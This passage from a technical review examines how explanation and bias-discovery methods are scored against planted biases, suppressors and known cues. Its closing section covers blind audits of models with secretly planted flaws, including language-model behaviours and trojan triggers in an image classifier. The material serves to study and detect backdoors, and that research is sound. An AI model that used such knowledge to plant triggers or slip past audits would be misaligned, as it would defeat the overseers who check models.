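The background $x_2$ alone is useless, because it takes the same values equally often for both labels. The object $x_1$ alone is only moderately useful. Its possible values are −2, 1 and 4 for one label and −4, −1 and 2 for the other, and no single cut-off gets more than two thirds of the cases right. But a model that computes

$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

is always right. $x_2$ is the suppressor.

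If $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, then $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = 3$. An attribution method that multiplies each feature by its weight gives 4 to the object and −3 to the background. If the lighting value $n$ were 100, it would give 101 and −100, although the output would still be 1. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier mathematical analysis by some of the same researchers, which found that many popular methods can give a suppressor arbitrarily high importance.

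They count this attribution as a mistake because they define a feature as important only if it is statistically related to the label. But in an intervention test, changing $x_2$ from 3 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4, so the model clearly uses the background and the attribution is right about the model.

The appropriate standard depends on what the explanation is for. Clark and colleagues argue that users often expect highlighted features to be related to the outcome. A doctor who sees a highlighted area in a scan may conclude that the area is diseased, when the model only uses it to adjust for contrast. This is a good reason to explain to users what a heatmap means. But as a test of whether an explanation describes the model, the benchmark can penalise a heatmap for being faithful. This could partly explain the lower scores on smoothed noise, but it doesn't apply to independent noise,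 where one background pixel carries no information about any other.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a model may rely on only some of the pixels in a shape. They therefore include a score equivalent to relevance mass accuracy, which doesn't penalise a heatmap for leaving out pixels as long as its relevance lies within the shapes.

Experimenters who plant a bias have to decide in advance how to treat suppressors. If a discovery method reports that a model uses background lighting, and changing the lighting changes the output, the report is not a false discovery, even if nobody planted that cue.

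### Two benchmarks from 2026

In their framework, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the interventions from FunnyBirds to three other kinds of data. The first is black-and-white silhouettes of the birds. The second turns each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording each point's distance from the centre. To measure how important the wings are, the researchers remove them from the silhouette and recompute the time series. The third is a table of three numerical features.

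They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The main score, similarity, scales the true and estimated importance values so that each set adds up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values for each component. If the true values are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the estimates are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
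|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
| Table | Plain gradients, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful. The low values for silhouettes may be partly because the benchmark's ground truth gives every pixel of a removed part the same importance. If a network recognises a wing by its tip, a heatmap that correctly marks only the tip loses points. How methods rank also depends on the score used. LIME had the lowest similarity on silhouettes but by far the best result, 0.932, on a score that measures how well a heatmap separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones.

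The time-series model was poor, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect) of 0.63. The researchers rightly argue that this doesn't invalidate the test. Even a bad model uses some features and ignores others, and an intervention can show which. If the ground truth came from the data instead, accurate explanations of a bad model would score badly.

The result for tables needs more caution. All three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the correct label depends on whether

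$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

exceeds 0.6. The researchers define a feature's true importance as the change in the model's output when the feature falls by a single step. A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change, which is almost the same thing. Its score of 0.980 is therefore close to guaranteed by the definition.

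Model-level ground truth always depends on the intervention used to define it. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0.5$, lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the sum above by about 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at its peak, while lowering $x_3$ by one step reduces it by about 0.0014. By this standard, $x_3$ is more than 20 times as important as $x_1$. Setting each feature to zero instead reverses the order, reducing the sum by 0.5 for $x_1$ and by 0.09 for $x_3$. Both results are correct for the intervention used, so a benchmark has to choose an intervention that fits its purpose. For a planted square, the natural choice is to add or remove the whole square.

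*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) plants a shortcut in a model's reasoning instead of a visible mark. The model sees a grid of coloured shapes and a question such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The researchers trained two models with the same architecture on different pictures. In the first model's pictures, some red squares are not left of the blue circle, so the model has to take position into account. In the second model's pictures, all red squares are left of the blue circle, so the model can count every red square and ignore the rest of the question.

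The evidence that the model uses the planted shortcut is better than in most earlier work. The shortcut model answered 100 percent of questions correctly on its own kind of pictures, but only 49 percent on pictures with red squares in the wrong places. Its accuracy was 8 percent on questions that specify both colour and shape and refer to two other objects, and 14 percent on those that refer to three. It stayed at 100 percent on questions without positions, such as whether there is a red circle, so the new pictures did not simply confuse the model. The most direct evidence for the intended shortcut would be wrong answers that equal the total number of red squares.

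Belsare and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods can distinguish the two models. They measured how much relevance each method assigned to the objects that determine the correct answer. MultiViz scored about 0.44 for both models. MultiSHAP scored 0.689 for the shortcut model and 0.616 for the model that reasons about positions. They conclude that widely used methods fail to distinguish genuine reasoning from shortcuts.

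These averages are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers define the objects that determine the answer as the blue circle and the red squares to its left. On its own pictures, the shortcut model needs only the red squares, which are all in this set, so a perfectly faithful heatmap could score 1 for both models. Faithful heatmaps should differ on the blue circle, which only the reasoning model needs, and on red squares that are not to its left. Recolouring one of those squares lowers the shortcut model's count by one but doesn't change the reasoning model's answer.

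Belsare and colleagues also look at these misplaced squares, which provide stronger evidence against MultiSHAP. In pictures containing them, MultiSHAP highlighted all the red squares, including those that could not affect the correct answer. If the reasoning model takes positions into account, as its accuracy on these pictures suggests, the heatmaps misrepresent it.

Another of their tests shows how hard it can be to define the right explanation. EMAP estimates how much of a model's performance depends on combining the picture with the question. It attributed about 60 percent of the shortcut model's predictive power to such combinations, which the researchers call a hallucination because the model doesn't reason about positions. But the shortcut model has to combine the two, because it reads "red squares" in the question and counts them in the picture. Although the proof of use showed which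 shortcut the model takes, it didn't establish what number EMAP should return.

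## How discovery methods score against known biases

Once experimenters have planted a bias and shown that a model uses it, they can score a discovery method by what it finds. Few studies have done this, and those that have define success differently.

### When is an artefact found?

Most of the scores build on precision and recall. Suppose 20 of 100 stop signs have a yellow square, and a discovery method returns a cluster of 25 signs, 15 of them with the square. Precision is the share of the cluster that is right, 15/25 = 0.6. Recall is the share of marked signs that the cluster contains, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines the two and is low if either of them is low:

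$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

The same formula works for findings instead of pictures. If a model uses four biases and a method reports five, two of them real, then precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. Scores for findings and pictures can differ. For example, an analyst who opens the cluster of 25 signs would notice the yellow squares at once, so the bias counts as found even though the cluster is far from perfect. Nearly all published F1 scores are for pictures.

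They also need a baseline. A method that marked every sign as having the square would have a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, the true share of marked signs, so its F1 would be $2p/(1+p)$. That is 0.67 if half the signs have the square and 0.33 if a fifth do.

### SpRAy on stop signs

Gautam and colleagues ran SpRAy on their traffic signs with the planted yellow square. They split the pictures of the affected class into two clusters and checked how well one of them matched the pictures with the square. They tried SpRAy on ordinary LRP heatmaps, with one heatmap per picture, and on their own prototype heatmaps, with the ten for each picture joined end to end. They compared it with five multi-view clustering methods, which treat the ten heatmaps as ten views of the same picture and look for a grouping that fits them all. These are the F1 scores:

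| Clustering method | Square on half of the stop signs | Square on a fifth | Backdoor (15%, labelled "speed limit") |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy, LRP heatmaps | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| SpRAy, prototype heatmaps | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| SiMVC | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| CoMVC | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Co-Reg | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| WMSC | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| MCGC | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

SpRAy's F1 of 0.68 is barely above the 0.67 that marking every sign would have scored. Gautam and colleagues also give the counts for SpRAy's best single-prototype result, which has the same F1. Of 1,392 stop signs, 696 had the square. The "artefact" cluster contained all of these and 643 of the 696 signs without it.

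When a fifth of the signs had the square, SpRAy did much worse than the lazy method. On LRP heatmaps, its accuracy was 72.9 percent but its F1 was only 0.04. Accuracy can be misleading here because calling every sign unmarked would be right 80 percent of the time. If the set again had 1,392 signs, these scores mean that the smaller cluster contained about 8 of the 278 marked signs and about 100 unmarked ones.

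SpRAy did well on one backdoor test. Gautam and colleagues explain that these LRP heatmaps contain negative relevance from the stop sign as well as positive relevance for "speed limit", which makes the backdoor pictures stand out. But the backdoor pictures also show stop signs in a class otherwise full of speed limit signs, so a clustering method could separate them by the sign's shape. A high score in this column therefore doesn't show that the method detected the square.

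Gautam and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative to SpRAy, tested SpRAy with the number of clusters fixed at two. An analyst would normally look for an eigengap and then inspect the pictures. When they grouped the prototypes for the half-marked signs by hand, Gautam and colleagues found three strategies, based on the square, the lettering and the corners of the sign. SpRAy may therefore have split the signs by a difference other than the square.

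This only partly excuses the result, because the other methods also had to produce two clusters and most of them found the square. Co-Reg and WMSC are spectral methods like SpRAy and used the same prototype heatmaps, so the information was available. SpRAy lost it, probably by treating ten joined heatmaps as one long list of numbers. Still, the experiment covers only one collection of signs and one type of network. It also didn't cluster an unbiased model's heatmaps, where a method that always returns two clusters would have reported an "artefact" too.

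### SpRAy with people choosing the settings

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy more help. For their comparison of correction methods, they needed to know which pictures contained the misleading cue, and they tried to recover this with SpRAy on five image datasets:

- In Squares, the network judges whether a small square is dark or bright, and the cue is the brightness of the background.
- In CelebA Smiling, it judges whether a celebrity is smiling, and the cue is how opaque an added watermark is.
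- In CelebA Blond, it judges whether the person is blond, and the cue is gender.
- In Camelyon17, it looks for breast cancer metastases in tissue, and the cue is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- In Follicles, it judges how mature an ovarian follicle is, and the cue is the follicle's size, which is naturally correlated with maturity.

Apart from Follicles, each dataset came in two versions of 1,000 pictures each. In the symmetric version, each class had 490 pictures with its typical cue and 10 with the opposite one. In the asymmetric version, one class had 250 pictures with each cue, and the other was split 490 to 10. The networks learned the biases. On symmetric Squares, their accuracy on new pictures from the worst group was 1.8 percent.

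Delzer and Bender report what share of each SpRAy group had the right label, which is the group's precision. Their group sizes make it possible to calculate recall and F1 as well. For the ten-picture groups, which matter most for correcting a model, the results are:

| Ten-picture group | Pictures SpRAy assigned to it | Of these, correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric, dark class | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
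| Squares, symmetric, bright class | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Squares, asymmetric, bright class | 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Smiling, symmetric, not smiling | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Smiling, symmetric, smiling | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric, metastases | 11 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric, metastases | 11 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

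These seven F1 scores average 0.77, but there were twelve such groups. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels for the other five: all three in CelebA Blond, one in asymmetric Smiling and one in symmetric Camelyon17. Counting these failures as zero lowers the average to 0.45. On Follicles, precision ranged from 63.4 to 96.5 percent across the four groups.

Even these results are close to a best case. Delzer and Bender tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of shrinking the heatmaps. They then drew many two-dimensional maps and marked the clusters by hand. Four automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable labels. Delzer and Bender knew all along which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results.

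In the search, CelebA heatmaps that made sense to a person often clustered badly, while poor-looking heatmaps on Squares clustered very well. Delzer and Bender conclude that clustering depends less on how good each heatmap looks than on whether heatmaps are consistent within a group and distinct between groups. This is direct evidence that scoring single heatmaps can't replace scoring the clusters.

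### Why complex cues and small groups are hard to find

A bright background affects a whole picture in much the same way every time, so the heatmaps share a pattern. Gender cues vary from one photograph to another. One heatmap may highlight a beard, another a hairline and a third the absence of make-up, so a clustering algorithm may not group two pictures together even when the network relies on gender in both.

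The watermark in CelebA Smiling is difficult for another reason. Every picture has one, and only its opacity varies. The experimenters split this continuous scale in the middle to make two groups, so two faces with opacities of 0.49 and 0.51 belong to different groups but have almost the same heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues' copyright tag was an easier case because a horse picture either had it or didn't.

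Small groups are even harder to detect. In a class of 500 pictures, the $k = \log n$ rule links each heatmap to its six nearest neighbours. If ten of the pictures belong to a rare group, each of them has only nine others of its kind to link to, and 490 of the common kind. Unless the ten rare heatmaps are very similar to one another, most of their links will go to the majority, and they won't form a separate cluster. Delzer and Bender suspect that their rare pictures were too varied to form one.

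Group size can't be the whole explanation, though. SpRAy's two groups were only 71.3 and 64.5 percent correct, against 50 percent for guessing, in the class of asymmetric Camelyon17 with 250 pictures of each kind. Yet it found the group of ten in the other class with an F1 of 0.86. The colour cast may have been too subtle in healthy tissue.

SpRAy also grouped images by features that nobody had planted. Some Camelyon17 images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance all of these were in the healthy class. SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these features as distractions because they had no labels to check them against, but a network could well have learned to use a black bar that appears in only one class. An intervention test, such as adding the bar to images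 of diseased tissue, would show whether SpRAy failed to find the bias or found a different one.

Another problem is that the gender labels in CelebA Blond describe the data, not the strategies the network learned. The network trained on symmetric CelebA Blond still got 38.2 percent right in its worst group, so it must have relied partly on features other than gender. A perfect account of its strategies would therefore not match the gender labels.

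How much SpRAy's labels help to correct a model is not a reliable measure of their quality, as Delzer and Bender's results show. They tested RR-ClArC, which trains a network to respond less to a concept vector for the cue, and measured average group accuracy, which gives all four combinations of class and cue equal weight. On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC raised this accuracy from 51.3 to 68.7 percent with true labels but only to 57.0 percent with SpRAy's, which fits the poor quality of SpRAy's labels there. But on symmetric Squares, where SpRAy mislabelled 3 pictures out of 1,000, the same method reached 79.6 percent with true labels and 86.8 percent with SpRAy's. Three wrong labels can hardly explain a seven-point improvement. Delzer and Bender blame the validation sets, which contained only two pictures from each rare group, so the choice of settings was partly luck.

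Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the most consistent correction method in the study, needed no group labels. It generates altered pictures that change the model's answer, has a teacher check whether the true class changed too, and retrains the model on the pictures where it didn't. In these experiments, the teacher was an unbiased network standing in for a human expert. CFKD achieved the highest average group accuracy in six of nine cases. Bender helped develop CFKD, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

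### Finding concepts through a model's mistakes

Other discovery methods return directions inside the network. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use the model's mistakes to find them. If a network relies on water to recognise waterbirds, it will tend to miss waterbirds on land and mistake landbirds on water for waterbirds. Adding the "water" direction to its activations would correct the first kind of mistake, and removing it would correct the second. A concept that describes the bird itself should show this pattern less strongly.

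Their method needs pictures with class labels, but no labels for the cue. It has four steps:

1. Cut patches from the pictures that the network assigns to a class, and record their activations in a late layer.
2. Break the activations down into about ten concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each patch as a sum of recurring patterns and allows no negative amounts.
3. For every misclassified picture, shift the activations in the direction that most reduces the error, without changing the network's weights.
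4. Record which concepts this switches on or off.

The bias score of a concept is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{\text{FN}} + E_{\text{FP}}\right)$$

where $E_{\text{FN}}$ is the net share of misses in which the shift switches the concept on, and $E_{\text{FP}}$ the net share of false alarms in which it switches the concept off. A concept with values of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.6. Vitry and colleagues flag everything above 0.55.

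They used three standard test sets. In each, the cue and the class had a correlation of 0.95 in the training data. Waterbirds contains photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CelebA has the same task and cue as Delzer and Bender's CelebA Blond. In Colored MNIST, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour.

They scored the flagged concepts using the Matthews correlation coefficient between two yes-or-no variables, whether the concept is active for a test picture and whether the picture has the known cue. The coefficient is 0 if the variables are unrelated, and its absolute value is 1 if they match perfectly. They averaged the absolute values over all statistically significant concept-cue pairs. For Colored MNIST, the ranges cover the different sets of pictures they used to look for mistakes.

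| Test set | Flagged concepts per model | Correlation with the cue, flagged concepts | Correlation, other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4.3 | 0.389 | 0.154 |
| CelebA | 3.2 | 0.163 | 0.124 |
| Colored MNIST, biased models | 2.7 to 5.7 | 0.399 to 0.479 | 0.140 to 0.261 |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased models | 1.4 to 2.1 | 0.027 to 0.038 | 0.043 to 0.046 |

Suppose 50 pictures show water and 50 do not. A concept that is active in 35 of the pictures with water and 15 of those without has a correlation of 0.4, about the average for Waterbirds, and would identify the background correctly in 70 percent of cases. A concept that is active in 29 and 21 has a correlation of 0.16, about the average for CelebA, and would identify the cue correctly in 58 percent. The flagged CelebA concepts are therefore only slightly better at indicating gender than a coin toss or the concepts the method did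 not flag.

Vitry and colleagues point out that 96.9 percent of the flagged CelebA concepts were significantly associated with gender, but so were 76.8 percent of the others. With thousands of test pictures, even a very weak association is statistically significant, so significance doesn't help much to distinguish a bias from anything else in a face.

The unbiased Colored MNIST models are the most useful part of the experiment, because few studies of discovery methods include such a control. These models had not learned to use colour, yet the method flagged between one and two concepts per model on average. Vitry and colleagues emphasise that the flagged concepts had no real correlation with colour and conclude that the method does not invent biases. This is right for colour, but an analyst who didn't know about colour would still have received one or two false discoveries. Suppressing the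 flagged concepts also reduced accuracy in the worst group from 88.3 percent to 82.4 or 75.5 percent, depending on the pictures used.

Recall is harder to determine. Each of the ten digits has its own colour, but the method flagged at most 5.7 concepts per biased model on average, so it presumably missed several colours. It never found the grey paired with the digit nine. The researchers suggest that the network treated grey as the default.

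Suppressing concepts is also an intervention test, and for the biased models its results contradict the correlations on CelebA and Colored MNIST. On CelebA, where the correlation with gender was weak, suppression raised accuracy in the worst group from 43.4 to 53.8 percent. On Colored MNIST, where the correlation with colour was strong, suppression lowered accuracy from 31.2 percent to between 15.0 and 30.4 percent. Both measures looked good only on Waterbirds, where suppression raised accuracy from 45.9 to 63.8 percent, compared with 43.7 percent when the same number of randomly chosen concepts were suppressed.

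On CelebA, the method may have found real features other than gender. One flagged concept seemed to capture the length and shape of hair, and another seemed to capture the darkness of the background. If the network uses hair length, a report of "hair length" is correct, and a score based on gender labels undervalues it. The opposite result on Colored MNIST may be due to entanglement, as the researchers suggest. If colour and shape share a direction in the network, removing one damages the other.

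### Concepts found in the data

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) searches for biases in a dataset without examining a model trained on it. It uses a sparse autoencoder on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature serves as a candidate concept, such as "beach".

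The method then sorts each class's concepts into those that belong to the class and those that are context. It measures how well CLIP matches a picture to the class name with the part showing the concept hidden, then again with everything else hidden. Suppose the match is 0.30 for a whole picture of a sea turtle, 0.20 without the shell and 0.27 with only the shell. The shell's necessity is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and its sufficiency is 0.27/0.30 = 0.9, so their average is 1.2. Concepts with unusually high averages are treated as part of the class, and the rest as context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts.

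This can produce useful findings. About 75 percent of the leatherback sea turtles in ImageNet are on beaches and only 15 percent are underwater, so a model trained on these pictures might well learn to look for sand. But the method can also flag a concept that is just as common in every other class and therefore useless for telling the classes apart. If five context concepts have activations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.2, so the method flags the last one, however common it is in other classes. Since only a few features are active in any picture, most classes will have some concept above the threshold, whether or not the dataset is biased.

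Choi and Lim tested whether ConceptScope's concepts can predict the labels in six annotated collections, including the backgrounds in Waterbirds and the facial attributes in CelebA. They report better F1 scores than for labels taken from automatic captions. The captions were a weak baseline, as those from BLIP-2 had an average F1 of only 0.37 for the Waterbirds backgrounds and 0.27 for the CelebA attributes. The test also measures only how well ConceptScope recognises features such as backgrounds. Even perfect recognition of water would not show whether a particular classifier relies on it. ConceptScope can suggest what to test in a model, but these scores do not evaluate a meta-explanation.

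### Words that describe what a model prefers

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do examine a model's behaviour, and their output is words. They study vision-language models that search for pictures. Given a query such as "person", the model ranks a collection of pictures that all show people. A second model writes a caption for each picture, and a third extracts the things mentioned, such as "smiling" or "tie". For each of these, SPELUNKA compares how common it is among the $k$ top-ranked pictures and in the whole collection:

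$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top-}k}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

The method reports a word if its frequency among the top-ranked pictures differs from its overall frequency by a statistically significant amount. When Parent and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of faces, for "person" with a model called AIMv2, "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common among the top-ranked pictures than overall. A search for "good" favoured smiling faces.

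Captions are unreliable, so the researchers prove that errors in them need not reverse a finding. Let $\alpha$ be the share of smiling faces that the captions describe as smiling, and $\beta$ the share of other faces that they wrongly describe that way. The expected observed difference is then $(\alpha - \beta)$ times the true one, so its direction is right as long as the captions are better than chance ($\alpha > \beta$). For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.1 and smiles are 30 percentage points more common at the top, the captions will show a difference of about 15 points.

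The proof assumes that the captions are equally reliable for all pictures. Suppose 40 percent of pictures show smiles, both among the top-ranked pictures and overall, but the captions mention 70 percent of the smiles in the top-ranked pictures and only 50 percent overall, perhaps because the top-ranked faces are larger and clearer. With $\beta$ at 0.1 throughout, the captions would mention smiles in 34 percent of the top-ranked pictures and 26 percent of all pictures, so SPELUNKA would find an 8-point difference that doesn't exist. Parent and colleagues got similar results with other captioning models, which is reassuring, but those models could share the same weakness.

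They repeated the search on a second collection of faces to check that the associations belong to the model and not to one collection. Of 15 associations that appeared in both, 14 had the same direction. This would be very unlikely by chance, but matching direction is a lenient criterion because it ignores size. With one CLIP model, shirts were 6.1 points more common at the top in the first collection and only 0.4 points more common in the second, which still counts as agreement.

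Parent and colleagues' main score measures how well the words SPELUNKA selects predict which pictures the model ranks highly. It is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and SPELUNKA averaged 0.93 for 16 words across four datasets. It beat four baselines, including one adapted from Domino, a method that looks for groups of errors. The score measures a link with the model's own behaviour, so experimenters don't need to know the bias in advance. However, some predictive power is built in, because SPELUNKA selects words that are unusually common or rare among the top-ranked pictures. The score also doesn't account for associations that SPELUNKA missed. Tests with planted associations can reveal such misses, and Parent and colleagues report that SPELUNKA recovered the planted associations too, including an artificial link with grayscale pictures.

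### Groups on which a model fails

Slice discovery methods look for groups of related inputs on which a model does badly. Researchers in this field have done more than most to test their methods against known answers. For *Domino* (2022), Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, medical images and time series, each with a known group on which a model fails. Domino identified 36 percent of these groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35 percent of the settings.

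Plumb, Johnson and colleagues addressed false discoveries in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2023). Their framework, SpotCheck, uses synthetic images to train models with known blind spots. It reports how many of the true blind spots a method finds and what share of the groups the method returns match none of them. They found that performance depends on how many blind spots a model has and which features define them, so a method's result on a model with one planted flaw may not carry over to a model with several.

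B2T, a keyword method from 2023, also works from errors. It captions the pictures a classifier gets wrong and picks out words that fit those pictures better than they fit the ones the classifier gets right. On CelebA, one such word is "man", because the classifier fails on blond men. An analyst can understand a keyword at a glance, but still has to check whether it describes the cause of the errors or only something that accompanies the cause.

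Choi and Lim object that error-based methods can't find a bias that causes no errors, such as reliance on the copyright tag when the tag appears only on horses. SpRAy could find the tag because it doesn't require errors. A slice can also be real without a Clever Hans strategy behind it. For example, a model may fail on blurred pictures just because they are hard to recognise.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

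The studies differ in almost every respect that affects a score:

| Study | What the experimenters planted or knew | What counted as a hit | Were false discoveries counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautam and colleagues | A yellow square on traffic signs | A picture in the right one of two clusters | Misplaced pictures, but no unbiased model |
| Delzer and Bender | Cue labels for five datasets | A picture with the right cue label | Misplaced pictures, but not unplanted cues |
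| Vitry and colleagues | Labels for colour, background and gender | A flagged concept that correlates with the cue | In part, with unbiased Colored MNIST models |
| Choi and Lim | Annotations of six collections | A concept that predicts the annotation | Wrong predictions for pictures, not wrongly flagged biases |
| Parent and colleagues | The model's ranking, and some planted associations | A word that predicts which pictures rank highly | Only indirectly: 1 of 15 associations changed direction elsewhere |
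| Domino | A group of failures in each of 1,235 settings | A returned group that matches the known one | Not in the 36 percent |
| SpotCheck | Blind spots in models trained on synthetic pictures | Returned groups that cover a blind spot | Yes, as a separate rate |

The same result can score very differently depending on the metric. For the non-smiling faces in Delzer and Bender's symmetric dataset, SpRAy put 30 of 500 pictures in the rare group. Of these, 6 belonged there, and SpRAy missed 4 others that did. That gives an accuracy of 94 percent, a recall of 0.60, a correlation with the true labels of 0.32 and an F1 of 0.30. Comparing Vitry and colleagues' 0.389 for Waterbirds with Gautam and colleagues' 0.45 for SpRAy does not show which method is better. The 0.45 is worse than the score from marking every sign, while the 0.389 is well above the zero expected of an unrelated concept.

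Converting all results to the same measure would not solve the problem either, because the tasks differ in difficulty. SpRAy's F1 on rare groups ranges from 0.30 to 1.00 within a single study, depending on the cue. The amount of human help also differed. Gautam and colleagues left the clustering to an algorithm, while Delzer and Bender marked clusters by hand after a long search. SpRAy scored much better in the second study, but we can't tell whether this was due to the easier cues or the human help.

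None of these studies tests a concept method, a keyword method and SpRAy on the same biased models. They directly compare only methods that produce the same type of output. Gautam and colleagues compare clusters with clusters, and the baselines in SPELUNKA are methods that its developers adapted to its task.

### Test sets with public answers

Several of these studies use Waterbirds and CelebA because the datasets are free, familiar and labeled for the cue. This makes them convenient for testing whether a method can represent a known bias. They are much weaker tests of whether it can find an unknown one, because a program that ignored the model and always printed "background" for Waterbirds and "gender" for CelebA would get both right.

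No researcher would submit such a program, but knowing the answer can influence a method in less obvious ways. Vitry and colleagues chose their patch size and number of concepts partly by checking how well the concepts matched the background in Waterbirds. They also set the threshold of 0.55 after comparing bias scores with the known cues in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST. They then used the same settings on CelebA, which is a fairer test, and the correlation with the known cue was less than half as high. Tuning may not explain the difference, because gender is also a harder cue than a background.

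Prior knowledge can also affect how someone names a finding. A person who knows about Waterbirds and sees patches of bamboo among the landbirds will immediately think "background", while someone who doesn't know the dataset might wonder about the colour green or thin vertical lines. Methods that use language models to name concepts may have a similar advantage, because descriptions of these test sets have been on the web for years and could be in the models' training data.

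Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent and partly wrong. Vitry and colleagues' test images include only 180 blond men, compared with 9,767 women who are not blond, so the accuracy for the worst group can depend on very few faces. Gender is also the only cue that counts, so a method gets no credit for discovering that the classifier relies on background colour, even though that is the kind of bias nobody had specified in advance.

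## Blind audits of models with hidden flaws

Researchers who already know the spurious correlation in Waterbirds can tune a method to find it, even unintentionally. A blind audit prevents this by splitting the work between two parties. One party plants a flaw in a model and keeps it secret. The other searches for the flaw with a given set of tools and a fixed budget, then submits an answer. The first party reveals the flaw only after receiving the answer, which it then marks.

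### The rules of an audit

The searchers usually know something about the flaw. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tells the searcher, a language model, that the model under test has one planted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a harder version in which there may be nothing to find. However, its prompts tell the searcher to commit to the most likely behaviour even on weak evidence, which could encourage false alarms.

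Searchers' access to the model also varies. With black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's internal activations. Their budget may be a number of hours or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to mark, but searchers can succeed by guessing. Free text needs a judge. Sheshadri and colleagues give a language model the true behaviour and the searcher's ten predictions, and it decides whether any of them captures the core of that behaviour. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, avoid a judge by requiring findings in a form that a program can check. If the flaw affects a group of patients, the searcher has to define the group by conditions such as age. The program then compares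 the reported group $A$ with the planted group $B$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The report can count as a hit only if $J$ is at least 0.5. If the planted group has 100 patients, the reported group has 120, and 80 patients are in both, $J$ is 80/140, or 0.57.

A good audit has two controls. One is a clean model, which shows how often searchers report a flaw that isn't there. The other is a searcher with the same budget but without the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) measures a tool by its uplift, the difference in success between searchers who have it and searchers who don't. If searchers find 60 percent of flaws with a tool and 50 percent without it, the uplift is only 10 percentage points.

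### Trojans in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of this kind for image models in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 trojans, each linking a trigger to a wrong output, in a network trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley. Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the look of jelly beans. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label a photograph "cicada". The patches worked on 92 to 98 percent of test pictures, the styles on 82 to 100 percent and the objects on only 31 to 43 percent.

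The researchers compared nine feature synthesis tools, which generate or assemble pictures that push the network towards a chosen class. For each tool, 100 people looked at its ten best pictures for every trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. No tool got them above 50 percent on average, and the best reached 49. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share $r$ who did recognise it follows from

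$$r + \frac{1 - r}{8} = 0.49$$

which gives an $r$ of about 0.42. No tool helped with the styles. Another group of 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools at once and did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Casper and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on an easier task, measuring how well their heatmaps marked a patch in pictures that already contained it. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector. SpRAy has a further limitation with trojans, because it can only find a trigger that appears in the pictures it clusters.

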